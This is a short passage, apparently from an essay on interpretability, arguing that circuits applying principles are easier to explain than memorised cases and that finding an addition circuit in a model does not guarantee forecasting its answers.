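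On this view, a circuit that applies a principle is easier to explain than thousands of memorised cases, and also more useful, because it works on new inputs. Cheng's thesis would lead us to expect that what is easier to explain is less useful. However, the best examples of circuits that apply principles still come from small networks and narrow tasks.

A model's mix of mechanisms also explains why finding a good circuit doesn't guarantee a good forecast. A model may contain a circuit that adds correctly and still answer "two plus five" from a memorised phrase or a shortcut. A forecaster has to know which mechanism will handle a particular input. The loading on the digit circuit is a rough measure of this. It is most useful when it is close to zero, because the model is then almost certainly not using its best method for arithmetic.
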